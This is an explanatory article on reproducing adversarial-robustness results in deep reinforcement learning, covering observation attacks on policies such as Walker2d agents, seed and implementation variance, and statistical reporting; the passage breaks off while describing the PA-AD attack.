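# Reproducing adversarial-robustness results in reinforcement learning: attacks, shared artifacts, checklists and benchmarks

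## What does it mean to reproduce an attack on a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent takes in its environment, it receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, control simulated robots and drive cars. Since 2017 they have also attacked trained agents, most often by feeding them slightly false readings, to measure how badly performance can fall. Papers that propose a defence report a score under attack, which other teams may then try to reproduce.

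Whether a reproduction succeeds depends on whether the score describes one trained agent, the agents that a training method usually produces, or the worst that any attacker could do.

### A robot that learns to walk

A common test problem is Walker2d, a flat, two-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The documentation page Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, from the software library that distributes the environment, gives the details. The *state* is the robot's full physical situation, that is, the position and velocity of every body part. The *observation* is what the agent receives: 17 numbers, namely one height, seven angles and nine velocities. It leaves out how far the robot has walked. The *action* is six numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the joints of the thighs, lower legs and feet. Each action earns the reward

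r = 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖²

which is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed v in metres per second, minus a small charge for large torques a. The episode ends when the torso drops too low or tilts by more than one radian, and otherwise after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

The *return* is the total reward in one episode. A robot that stood still without falling would collect about 1,000. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an average return of 4,620 for an ordinary agent trained on this task, which works out to a running speed of roughly 3.6 metres per second.

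The *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. In all the work discussed here it is a neural network. A *training run* starts with random weights and adjusts them over many steps as the robot moves, two million steps in the Walker2d runs of Zhang and colleagues. The *seed* is a number that initializes the program's random choices, and a different seed gives a different run. The saved weights at the end are a *checkpoint*. A walking robot produces its own training data by moving, unlike an image classifier, which learns from the same fixed pictures in every run. The robot's initial weights therefore influence which situations it encounters, and two runs of the same code can produce policies with different weaknesses.

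### Two ways to make it fall

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to show that small changes to the input at test time could ruin a trained policy. They worked with four Atari video games and three training algorithms. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, came from image classification. For each pixel it computes which direction of change makes the policy's preferred action less likely, then moves the pixel by a fixed amount ε in that direction:

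η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where x is the image, L is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action, and η is the perturbation. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.001 in many cases cut the score by half or more. That change is so small that it vanishes when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. In the same year Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared such perturbations with random noise and found them about ten times as effective.

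In their Atari experiments, Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm, kept only those that scored close to the best, and attacked at most three of them, averaging the results over ten episodes. The results therefore describe attacks on successful agents, and for some combinations they come from a single agent.

Zhang and colleagues gave this kind of attack a formal setting in 2020, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule p for how the state changes after each action. The adversarial version adds an attacker who stands between the environment and the policy. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, write this attacker as a function h, and one step then goes as follows:

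1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker replaces s with a false reading h(s), in which no value differs from the true one by more than ε. The readings that satisfy this form the ε-ball around s.
3. The policy, here the *victim*, chooses its action from the false reading: a ~ π(·|h(s)).
4. The environment moves on from the true state: s′ ~ p(·|s, a). The attacker has changed nothing in it directly.

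The expected return of the victim under this attacker is J(π∘h), where π∘h means "apply h, then π". If H_ε is the set of all attackers that respect the budget, the worst case for the victim is

J*(π, ε) = min J(π∘h), over all h in H_ε.

On Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues limited the perturbation to ε = 0.05 on normalised readings. Their strongest attack reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 4,620 to 914.

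This minimum exists, and in a small enough problem a computer can find it exactly. Once the victim is fixed, the attacker faces a reinforcement-learning problem where its actions are false readings and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved one on a small grid, where the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The agent used an exact table instead of a neural network and reached its goal when not attacked. Under the best attack, it repeatedly walked into a trap. Walker2d has infinitely many states, so researchers can only search for a good attacker and hope that it comes close to the minimum. Sun and colleagues point out that a search that only tries to spoil the current action can miss the minimum, since the worst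 attack may have to lead the victim through several harmless-looking steps towards a trap.

An *adversarial policy* controls another player in the victim's world. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who cannot tamper with the victim's readings but can, for example, move a second robot's body so that the victim, seeing it, acts badly. The rules of the game and the physics of that body limit the attack, rather than an ε-ball, and the score is usually a win rate. Walker2d has only one player, so it admits observation attacks but no adversarial policies. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between changes to what the agent observes and changes to how the environment responds. A policy that withstands the first kind may still fail under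 the second, for example when the floor becomes slippery.

### Reproduction, replication and re-evaluation

A *reproduction* is a result that another team obtains with the original authors' artifacts (their code, trained weights, configurations and raw results). A *replication* is the same result obtained with an implementation that the other team wrote itself. Different fields have used the two words in opposite ways, so readers need to check which meaning an author intends.

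According to Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and others used "reproducible" from the early 1990s for work whose figures a colleague could rebuild from the original code and data. In 2009, Chris Drummond swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in a machine-learning workshop paper, and other authors followed him. The swap had some precedent. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, notes that experimental scientists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories with different equipment, which is closer to Drummond's sense.

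The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, at first defined the words as Drummond had. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) then swapped the definitions. A 2019 "Results Replicated" badge therefore means that another team used the authors' artifacts, while a 2021 badge means that the team built its own. Machine learning researchers still disagree on the terms. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls both activities reproducibility, which is "dependent" if it uses the original code and data and "independent" if it doesn't. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) found that authors had used these terms to discuss at least eight topics.

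*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), from the US National Academies, uses "reproducibility" for work with the same data and code, and "replicability" for work with new data. Reinforcement learning fits these definitions awkwardly because an agent generates its own data, so rerunning the original code with a new seed falls between the two. What a second team tests depends on what it holds fixed. If it loads the released victim and the released attacker and replays the episodes, it tests the published number. If it loads the victim but trains a new attacker, it also tests whether the attack method works reliably. If it trains both from new seeds, it measures agents that were not in the paper, and a different score need not mean that anyone made a mistake. All three are reproductions. A replication adds further differences, some of which are easy to overlook. For example, the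 Walker2d robot's two feet had different friction up to version 4 of the environment and equal friction in version 5.

A *re-evaluation* runs a new attack on the original victim. Even if the original return under attack was measured correctly, it may be far above the worst case. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated their own earlier defence, SA-PPO, which trains a policy so that small changes in its observation cause only small changes in its action. On Walker2d, a defended agent had a return of 3,808 under their strongest attack from the year before, but only 2,908 under a new attack learned by reinforcement learning.

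Their two papers also show how hard it is to say what a rerun has confirmed. The 2020 paper had reported 2,168 for the same older attack, on a defended Walker2d agent with the same unattacked return (4,487) and the same budget. The tables alone do not show whether the agent, the attack settings or the number of attackers had changed. If a third team obtained 3,000, it could not tell which of the two figures it had come close to.

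### Three claims and the evidence for each

Papers on attacks or defences may make any of three claims and use the same table of scores to support each one.

- **Checkpoint claim:** this attack breaks this checkpoint. J(π∘h) is low for one π and one h.
- **Training-method claim:** this attack breaks agents trained this way. J(π∘h) is low for most of the policies that the method produces from different seeds, with h fitted to each.
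- **Worst-case claim:** this defence withstands all attacks within ε. J(π∘h) stays above some value c for every h in H_ε.

Confirming a checkpoint claim requires little more than the victim's weights, the attacker's weights and a simulator. Starting positions are random, so a rerun will not match the published result exactly, but the reported standard deviation indicates how close it should come. The ordinary Walker2d agent scored 914 under attack over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 54, so the standard error of its average is about 8 points. One defended agent in the same table scored 2,606 with a standard deviation of 1,256. Its standard error is about 180 points, and two measurements could easily differ by 400. If the return stays high when another team replays the released attacker, the claim is wrong or the simulator differs. If the release includes only the attack code, a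 failed reproduction is weaker evidence against the claim, because training an attacker also depends on a random seed. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim and reported the best. That is fair for a checkpoint claim, since a real attacker would also keep the best one, but this reasoning does not justify picking the best of five *victims* to represent a defence.

Supporting a claim about a training method requires attacking many agents trained with it. Gleave and colleagues used one attack method against three simulated sumo wrestlers trained from different seeds. The first fell over in 88% of games, while the attackers won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two. Attacking only the first would have supported a claim about that checkpoint but given a poor idea of the training method. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per setting for the main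 comparison in their 2020 paper, and in 2021 they trained 21, attacked them all and reported the median one. If an attack breaks 15 out of 15 agents, up to 18% of agents trained with that method could still resist it, at 95% confidence; with 21 out of 21, the figure is 13%. Huang and colleagues also tested transfer by computing perturbations on one policy and applying them to another from a separate training run. The scores still fell, though by less, which suggests that the weakness belongs partly to the task and the training method. A fresh batch of agents trained to the same recipe would refute a training-method claim if most of them survived a competent attack.

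The worst-case claim behaves differently, and the reason is in the definition of the minimum. For any attacker h that respects the budget,

J*(π, ε) ≤ J(π∘h).

Every attack thus gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Suppose that a paper claims a return of at least 2,500 under any attack. One attacker that reduces the return to 900 refutes the claim. A hundred attackers that reduce it only to 3,000 don't prove the claim, because they show only that the worst case is 3,000 or lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. It also insists on a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker may do and know, because without one it is unclear what would refute the claim. For example, an attack with ε = 0.1 does not refute a claim about ε = 0.05. The refutation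 is itself a checkpoint claim, which others can check if the attacker and the victim are both available.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a policy is robust, and the evidence is stronger when the attackers tried harder and used more varied methods. But the field's history offers little reassurance. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which still works in the state-adversarial setting, describes earlier defences as not robust enough against stronger attacks.

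A worst-case claim needs a proof, which researchers call a certificate. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues report that one of their defended agents for the Atari game Pong kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, but they could not prove that any of its actions would stay the same under every attack. The scores don't show whether the agent was safe and the proof method was too weak to establish it, or whether a better attack would have succeeded.

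Other certificates bound the return directly by adding random noise to every observation before the policy acts, which limits the effect of a small perturbation. In the standard bound, which *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) builds on, a policy that reaches a given return with probability p without an attack still reaches it under attack with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), where σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ε limits the perturbation over the whole episode, not at each step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), which extends certificates to measures of return that penalise risk, also uses a budget for the whole episode.

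An attacker who may shift each of Walker2d's 17 readings by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps can produce a total shift of 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5, in Euclidean norm. With noise of σ = 1, a robot that reaches a given return in 99.9% of episodes without an attack would be guaranteed to reach it in only about 0.03% of episodes under attack. A useful certificate of this type would have to assume a much weaker attacker than the one in the published attack tables. It would also hold only for that checkpoint with the noise added, so the next training run would need its own certificate.

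## Why do reinforcement-learning results vary between training runs and codebases?

Returns differ between training runs even when nobody attacks the agent. In the best-known demonstration, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a flat MuJoCo robot that runs on one front leg and one back leg. All ten runs used the same code, settings and algorithm (TRPO, which limits how far the policy may change at each update), and only the random seed differed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016, from a t-test averaged over the course of training).

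If the two curves had been labeled as different methods, a reader would have concluded that one was better. The p-value deserves less weight, because both groups came from the same process and any difference between them is chance. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will produce averages that look far apart. The experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead badly, which casts doubt on many published comparisons.

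### How a small difference grows

A seed usually fixes several random choices at once: the network's initial weights, the random actions that the agent tries while exploring, the order in which it learns from past experience, and any randomness in the environment. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pulled these apart. They used deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future score of each possible action and learns from a store of past experience. In their version every random choice had its own seed, and five runs on the Atari game Breakout ended with identical weights. They then let one source vary at a time, with five agents for each. After 20 million steps, the standard deviation of the final score, as a share of the average, was

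- 44% when only the initial weights varied,
- 38% when only the environment's randomness varied,
- 17% when only the exploratory actions varied,
- 12% when only the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU) varied,
- 7% when only the sampling of past experience varied.

Five agents are too few to trust this order in detail. The GPU figure is still striking, because in those runs every random choice was the same. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and computers round after each addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. From there the difference grows as follows:

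1. Two runs have weights that differ in the last digits. For tens of thousands of steps the agents still choose the same actions.
2. At some point two actions have almost equal estimated values, and the tiny discrepancy tips the choice.
3. The agents now see different screens and store different experience.
4. They learn from different data, so their weights move further apart and their choices differ more often.

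Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. Image classifiers are less exposed to it because their training images are fixed. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two kinds of learning with 100 runs per setting, measuring the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the task's score range. The gap was at most 5% for image classifiers, but averaged 29% over 21 robot-control tasks for PPO, a widely used successor to TRPO.

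Rounding can account for much of the spread between seeds. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained PPO agents to manage an investment portfolio, repeating the training with the same seed on the same device. The excess return on test data ranged from −83% to +307%, which covers 70% of the range across 100 different seeds. Part of that spread comes from using returns as the score, since nearly identical portfolios can earn very different returns. GPU physics simulators have a similar problem, and *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) states that its robot experiments are not perfectly reproducible on another system even with a fixed seed.

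Researchers can remove this source of variation, though doing so usually makes runs slower. With *GzDRL* (2026), a toolkit for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, five runs from one seed produced identical weights, while the final return varied by about 7% across five different seeds. Identical weights may still require an identical machine. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two computers with different GPUs and software and got two different learning curves. A fixed seed therefore helps another team rebuild a particular checkpoint, but it does not show how the method performs with other seeds, and it may favour one algorithm over another.

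### Settings, scaling and undocumented details

Researchers choose *hyperparameters*, such as the size of the network, before training starts. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell from 2,201 to −1,180 when they changed the policy network's two hidden layers from 64 units each to 400 and 300. With the original TRPO code, the same change lowered the return only from 1,939 to 1,791. A setting that suits one algorithm can work badly for another, so a baseline may score poorly in a comparison only because it was badly tuned.

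Reward scaling, which multiplies every reward by a positive constant, changes the size of the learning signal but not which policy is best. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied the rewards by less than about 0.01. The effect of scaling differed between environments and depended on other features of the network.

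Observation scaling subtracts a running average from each reading and divides the result by a running standard deviation. In *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020) tested it on six control tasks with ten seeds each. Scaling improved TRPO but lowered the returns of TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. It can also affect robustness scores, because an attack budget of ε = 0.05 on normalised readings allows a shift of 5% of each reading's standard deviation, which is calculated from the agent's own training data. Two runs with the same ε can therefore face attacks of different physical size.

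Much of this sits in code that papers barely describe. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine such details in the standard PPO code, among them reward scaling, limits on extreme observations, a special choice of initial weights and a learning rate that shrinks during training. TRPO, the algorithm that PPO was supposed to improve on, had run without them. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and details. On Walker2d the average returns were:

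| Algorithm | Without the extra details | With the extra details |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| PPO | 2,735 | 3,292 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the implementation details and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 501. Its lead shrinks to 242 when both have the details. If neither has them, TRPO leads by 56, which is within the noise. On Humanoid, a more complex walking robot, TRPO with the details scored 1,030 against PPO's 806. The Humanoid result may slightly overstate TRPO's performance relative to PPO's, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of details for TRPO but took PPO's from the existing code.

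### Codebases and environment versions

Two codebases for the same algorithm can differ in their implementation details. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

Different implementations of the same algorithm can still produce very different results. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular versions of PPO on 56 Atari games, training five agents per game with each version. Three versions beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. The three better versions also differed significantly from each other in nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three such differences would appear by chance, so some of the nine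 may be due to chance.

Hundal and colleagues traced part of the difference to the environment library. The Gym library let an episode run beyond 108,000 frames, while its successor, Gymnasium, stopped it there. On the game Atlantis, the original PPO code averaged 2.09 million points under the longer limit and 0.85 million under the shorter one. Setting the same limit everywhere removed the difference in three of the nine games. They also repeated an earlier study of the best settings for DDPG, using another library's version of the algorithm, and two of the study's three conclusions changed.

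A new simulator release can alter results even without an intended change to the physics. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared 75 pairs of releases of simple MuJoCo tasks. In 26 pairs, the robots' movements differed only by rounding errors smaller than 10⁻¹³, probably because a recompiled library added numbers in a different order. Such an error hardly matters in a short replay, but it can grow during training and produce a different agent. *Minari* (2026), a library for sharing recorded reinforcement-learning data, addresses version changes by storing the environment's specification with the data and checking the installed software against the versions listed by the dataset's creators.

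### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that two methods differ by Δ in true average return, and that their returns vary between seeds with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. A standard calculation gives the number of runs per method needed to detect the difference four times out of five, at the 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.85 (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning on language models. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, and a 2-point gain takes 99. The Walker2d results of Engstrom and colleagues imply standard deviations of about 610 for PPO and 340 for TRPO with the extra details. Detecting the difference of 242 between their mean scores would take about 66 agents per method. With five agents per method, the standard error of the difference is about 310, which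 is larger than the difference.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that variation between runs can make published rankings unreliable. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see which results a paper might have reported. Papers on this benchmark mostly used three or five runs and compared median scores across games, but those medians needed 50 to 100 runs to stabilize. In one case, the published scores probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. Agarwal and colleagues also found that some papers reported the best score reached during training while others reported the final score, and that this difference explained most of the apparent gains of two algorithms.

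They recommended three tools. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) is the average of the scores left after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. A *bootstrap interval* shows how much a summary might change with other runs. To compute it, researchers draw a new set of the same size from the observed runs, allowing repeats, and calculate the summary for that set. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. With several tasks, the *stratified* version draws runs separately within each task and then combines them. A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that exceed each score.

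Here is an invented example with eight runs of two methods on one task:

| Method | Returns of the eight runs | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600, 900, 3,900, 4,000, 4,100, 4,200, 4,300, 4,400 | 3,300 | 4,050 |
| B | 3,400, 3,500, 3,500, 3,600, 3,600, 3,700, 3,700, 3,800 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

B has the higher mean and A has the higher IQM. A does better in a typical run, but two of its eight runs failed, and the IQM excludes both. A suits someone who can train many agents and keep the best, but someone who can train only one may prefer B. The bootstrap interval for the mean runs from about 2,100 to 4,200 for A and from about 3,500 to 3,700 for B, so eight runs are too few to tell which method has the higher true mean.

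This weakness of the IQM matters for robustness research, which often studies the failures themselves. Tanaka and Mahmood found that 30% of PPO runs failed on a pendulum swing-up task, and that even a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not show these failures. They recommend showing the 5th, 50th and 95th percentile runs. A performance profile also shows the failures.

Researchers disagree about how many runs a bootstrap interval needs. Agarwal and colleagues found that, when they pooled results from 26 games, the interval was too narrow with three runs but good with ten. *Position* (2024), an argument about the limits of benchmarking, puts the minimum at 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment, which would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation. The two studies used different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The ten-run finding offers little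 support for a robustness table that reports Walker2d on its own line, because that result is not pooled with other tasks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests using the bootstrap by default, and the narrower interval from Student's t-distribution when the returns have a suitable shape.

### The two meanings of "±"

A trained agent's return also varies from one episode to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured this by training ten agents for each combination of three algorithms and five Atari games, then having each agent play 100 games. On Breakout, they report that PPO averaged 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 100 over 1,000 games. Individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level.

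Clary and colleagues found different sources of spread in their other games. On Q*bert, the scores of single agents trained with the A2C algorithm formed two clusters, so the average fell between them, at a score the agents seldom got. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the agents' scores were combined, so the difference was between training runs.

If n agents play m episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

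σ²_runs / n + σ²_episodes / (n·m)

Playing more episodes reduces the uncertainty in one agent's average return, but not the variation between training runs. For example, an agent's return might have a standard deviation of 54 over 50 episodes, while the spread between agents trained with the same method is 600. A table could correctly report ±54 for the spread over episodes, ±8 for the standard error of this agent's average, or ±600 for the spread over training runs. Only the last is a guide to what another team can expect when it trains its own agent. Robustness papers that choose one agent from a batch, by rules that differ between papers, usually report one of the first two.

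Recent papers vary in how clearly they state whether their reported variation is between episodes or between training runs. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) states that its standard deviations are over episodes, and that its eight seeds are too few to estimate the spread between runs. *Fuz-RL* (2026), which proposes a robust training method, describes its error bars as covering "10 episodes with 10 different random seeds". That could mean ten trained agents or one agent in ten differently seeded episodes. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates separate variances for training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations, using a method borrowed from educational testing.

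### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

The better recent papers report much more about their experiments than those of 2017 did. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports ten seeds, bootstrap intervals, the interquartile mean and exact software versions. On Walker2d, its new method, MR.Q, averaged 6,039 and an existing one, TD7, averaged 6,096, but their intervals overlap, so neither is clearly ahead. Even with ten seeds, the interval for a third method, TD-MPC2, runs from 1,659 to 4,220. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds to test how many were needed. Averaged over tasks, the 95% interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds were too few to rank the methods, and the main results use ten.

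Other papers still report too little. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026), for example, omits error bars because the extra runs would be expensive. Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) argues that a line of research reached incorrect conclusions because algorithms can rank differently after a little training than after a lot.

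The algorithms have become somewhat more consistent between runs. In Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison, TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of the environment, had an average spread of 12%, compared with 29% for PPO on the same tasks. Yet on 17 of 48 tasks, even TD-MPC's 95th percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. Each additional seed also takes more work in robustness research than in these comparisons, because every new victim needs its own attack.

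## Why does a robustness score depend on how hard the attacker tried?

Robustness tables usually report the *attacked return*, the victim's average return under the strongest attack the researchers tried. This is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so a careless attack makes a policy look safer than it is and can reverse the ranking of two policies.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked two HalfCheetah agents, one trained with ordinary PPO and one with their earlier defence, SA-PPO. Under random noise the ordinary agent averaged 5,486 and the defended one 3,619, so the ordinary agent looks better on that test alone. Under the strongest attack the ordinary agent averaged −660, which means it ran backwards, while the defended agent still averaged 3,028.

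### Noise and gradients

The simplest attack adds an independent random number between −ε and ε to each reading. It is weak because the random shifts partly cancel. Suppose the torque at one knee responds to small changes in reading i with slope gᵢ. Shifting every reading by ε in the harmful direction changes the torque by ε·Σ|gᵢ|, while random shifts typically change it by only ε·√(Σgᵢ²/3). If all n slopes are equally large, the deliberate shift is √(3n) times as effective, which is about 7 times for the 17 readings of Walker2d and 18 times for the 111 readings of Ant, a four-legged robot. Random noise is therefore a reasonable test of robustness to sensor error but a poor test of robustness to an attacker.

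Gradient attacks compute the harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller ones:

sₖ₊₁ = proj(sₖ + η · sign(∇L(sₖ)))

Here L grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action, η is the step size, and "proj" moves any value outside the ε-ball back to its edge. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues attacked their Atari agents with 10 steps, then attacked the most robust ones again with 50. The returns did not fall further, so the extra steps did not make this attack stronger, although an attack with a different aim might still have succeeded.

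The aim matters because the second-best action may be almost as good as the best. A *critic attack*, which Pattanaik and others introduced in 2018, instead uses the action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The attacker searches for the reading ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)). Q is evaluated at the true state s because the false reading doesn't change the robot's actual state.

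Zhang and colleagues noticed that the original version computed its gradient with the false reading in both positions, and found that correcting this made the attack work better. PPO learns only V(s), the value of being in a state, and has no Q, so researchers have attacked PPO agents by searching for the reading with the lowest V(ŝ). That reading describes a bad state, but a policy given a false reading that shows the agent about to fall may respond with a harmless action. The 2020 paper's ordinary Walker2d agent averaged 4,589 under this attack and 4,620 without any attack. A high score in the "critic" column of a table of PPO agents is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

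A critic attack also relies on a network that the victim needs only during training. If that network is inaccurate or its gradients are uninformative, the attack fails and the policy looks robust. Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that avoid this problem.

*Maximal action difference* (MAD) needs no critic. It searches for the reading that changes the policy's action the most, by maximising

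(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

where μ is the policy's average action and Σ describes how much the action varies at random. This quantity has zero gradient at the starting point ŝ = s, so the attack adds a little random noise to each step to get moving. Its weakness is that the largest change in action is not always the most harmful one.

*Robust Sarsa* trains a new critic for the attack. The attacker watches the victim play and fits Q by minimising

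Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]², over actions â close to a

The first term pushes the value of an action towards the reward r plus γ times the value of the next action, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The second term penalises the critic for large jumps in value when the action changes slightly, because such jumps are often network errors and would send the attack in a useless direction. The attacker then runs the critic attack with this Q.

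The penalty usually strengthens the attack. On the ordinary Hopper agent, a one-legged robot, the attacked return was 779 with the penalty and 2,757 without it. On the ordinary Humanoid agent, the penalty weakened the attack, and the return was 1,036 with it and 716 without it. The best penalty weight λ differs between victims, so an attacker has to try several values.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

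All the attacks described so far choose each false reading separately. Robust Sarsa accounts for the future through Q, but its Q is the return the victim would collect if nobody attacked it again. Sun and colleagues proved that such attacks can miss the worst case. The example below follows their proof, with invented numbers.

A victim can leave with 5 points or enter a room, where it takes either 10 points or nothing. Without an attack, it enters with probability 0.8 and then takes the 10 points with probability 0.9, so entering is worth 9 points on average. The attacker can shift the probability of entering by up to 0.2 and the probability of taking the 10 points by up to 0.6.

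- A short-sighted attacker compares 9 with 5 and discourages the victim from entering, which lowers the probability to 0.6. In the room it lowers the chance of the 10 points to 0.3, so the room is now worth 3. The victim's expected return is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8.
- A far-sighted attacker knows in advance that the room will be worth only 3. It encourages the victim to enter, with probability 1, and the expected return is 3.0.

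The better attacker first pushes the victim towards what looks like its best choice. Finding such plans is a reinforcement-learning problem.

### Learned attacks

Zhang and colleagues showed why the problem is an ordinary one. If the victim's policy π is fixed, its response to a false reading ŝ depends only on ŝ. The probability of the next state is then

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

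which depends only on the true state s and on the attacker's choice ŝ. That is the defining property of a Markov decision process, here with reward −r. The victim's worst-case value V satisfies

V(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], over all ŝ in the ε-ball around s

A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to the exact worst case. This works if the program can list all states, as in a small grid world. For a robot, Zhang and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network in 2021 and trained it as follows:

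1. The attacker reads the true state s and outputs a shift Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the ε-ball and shows the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The program records −r as the attacker's reward, and PPO updates the attacker.

They called this the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the optimum. Sun and colleagues named it SA-RL, the name still in use. The attacker must be able to run the victim many times but doesn't need access to its weights.

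SA-RL can plan ahead, but its attacker has to be trained, so the attacker's strength depends on the seed, the learning rates, the network and the PPO code, as any other agent's return does. The attacker needs tuning even when researchers use it to harden an agent during training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* lists the attacker's two learning rates and its entropy coefficient, which controls how much it explores, among the settings to tune.

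A badly trained attacker is weak, so the victim keeps a high return under attack and looks robust in a results table. Sun and colleagues saw this on Atari games, where an SA-RL attacker has to choose a shift for every pixel. On Pong, an ordinary agent scored 21 without an attack and 20 under SA-RL. A simple gradient attack with the same budget reduced the score to −10, and Sun and colleagues' own attack reduced it to −21, the lowest possible. In theory, the best SA-RL attacker is at least as strong as either of these, but the trained one barely lowered the score.

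Their attack, PA-AD, splits the work between a learned "director" and an "actor" that only solves an optimisation problem. On a robot, one step goes like this:

1. The director reads the true state and names an action that it wants the victim to take.
2. The actor uses the victim's gradients to find the reading within the ε-ball that brings the victim's action closest to the named one.
3. The victim acts, and the director receives −r as its reward.

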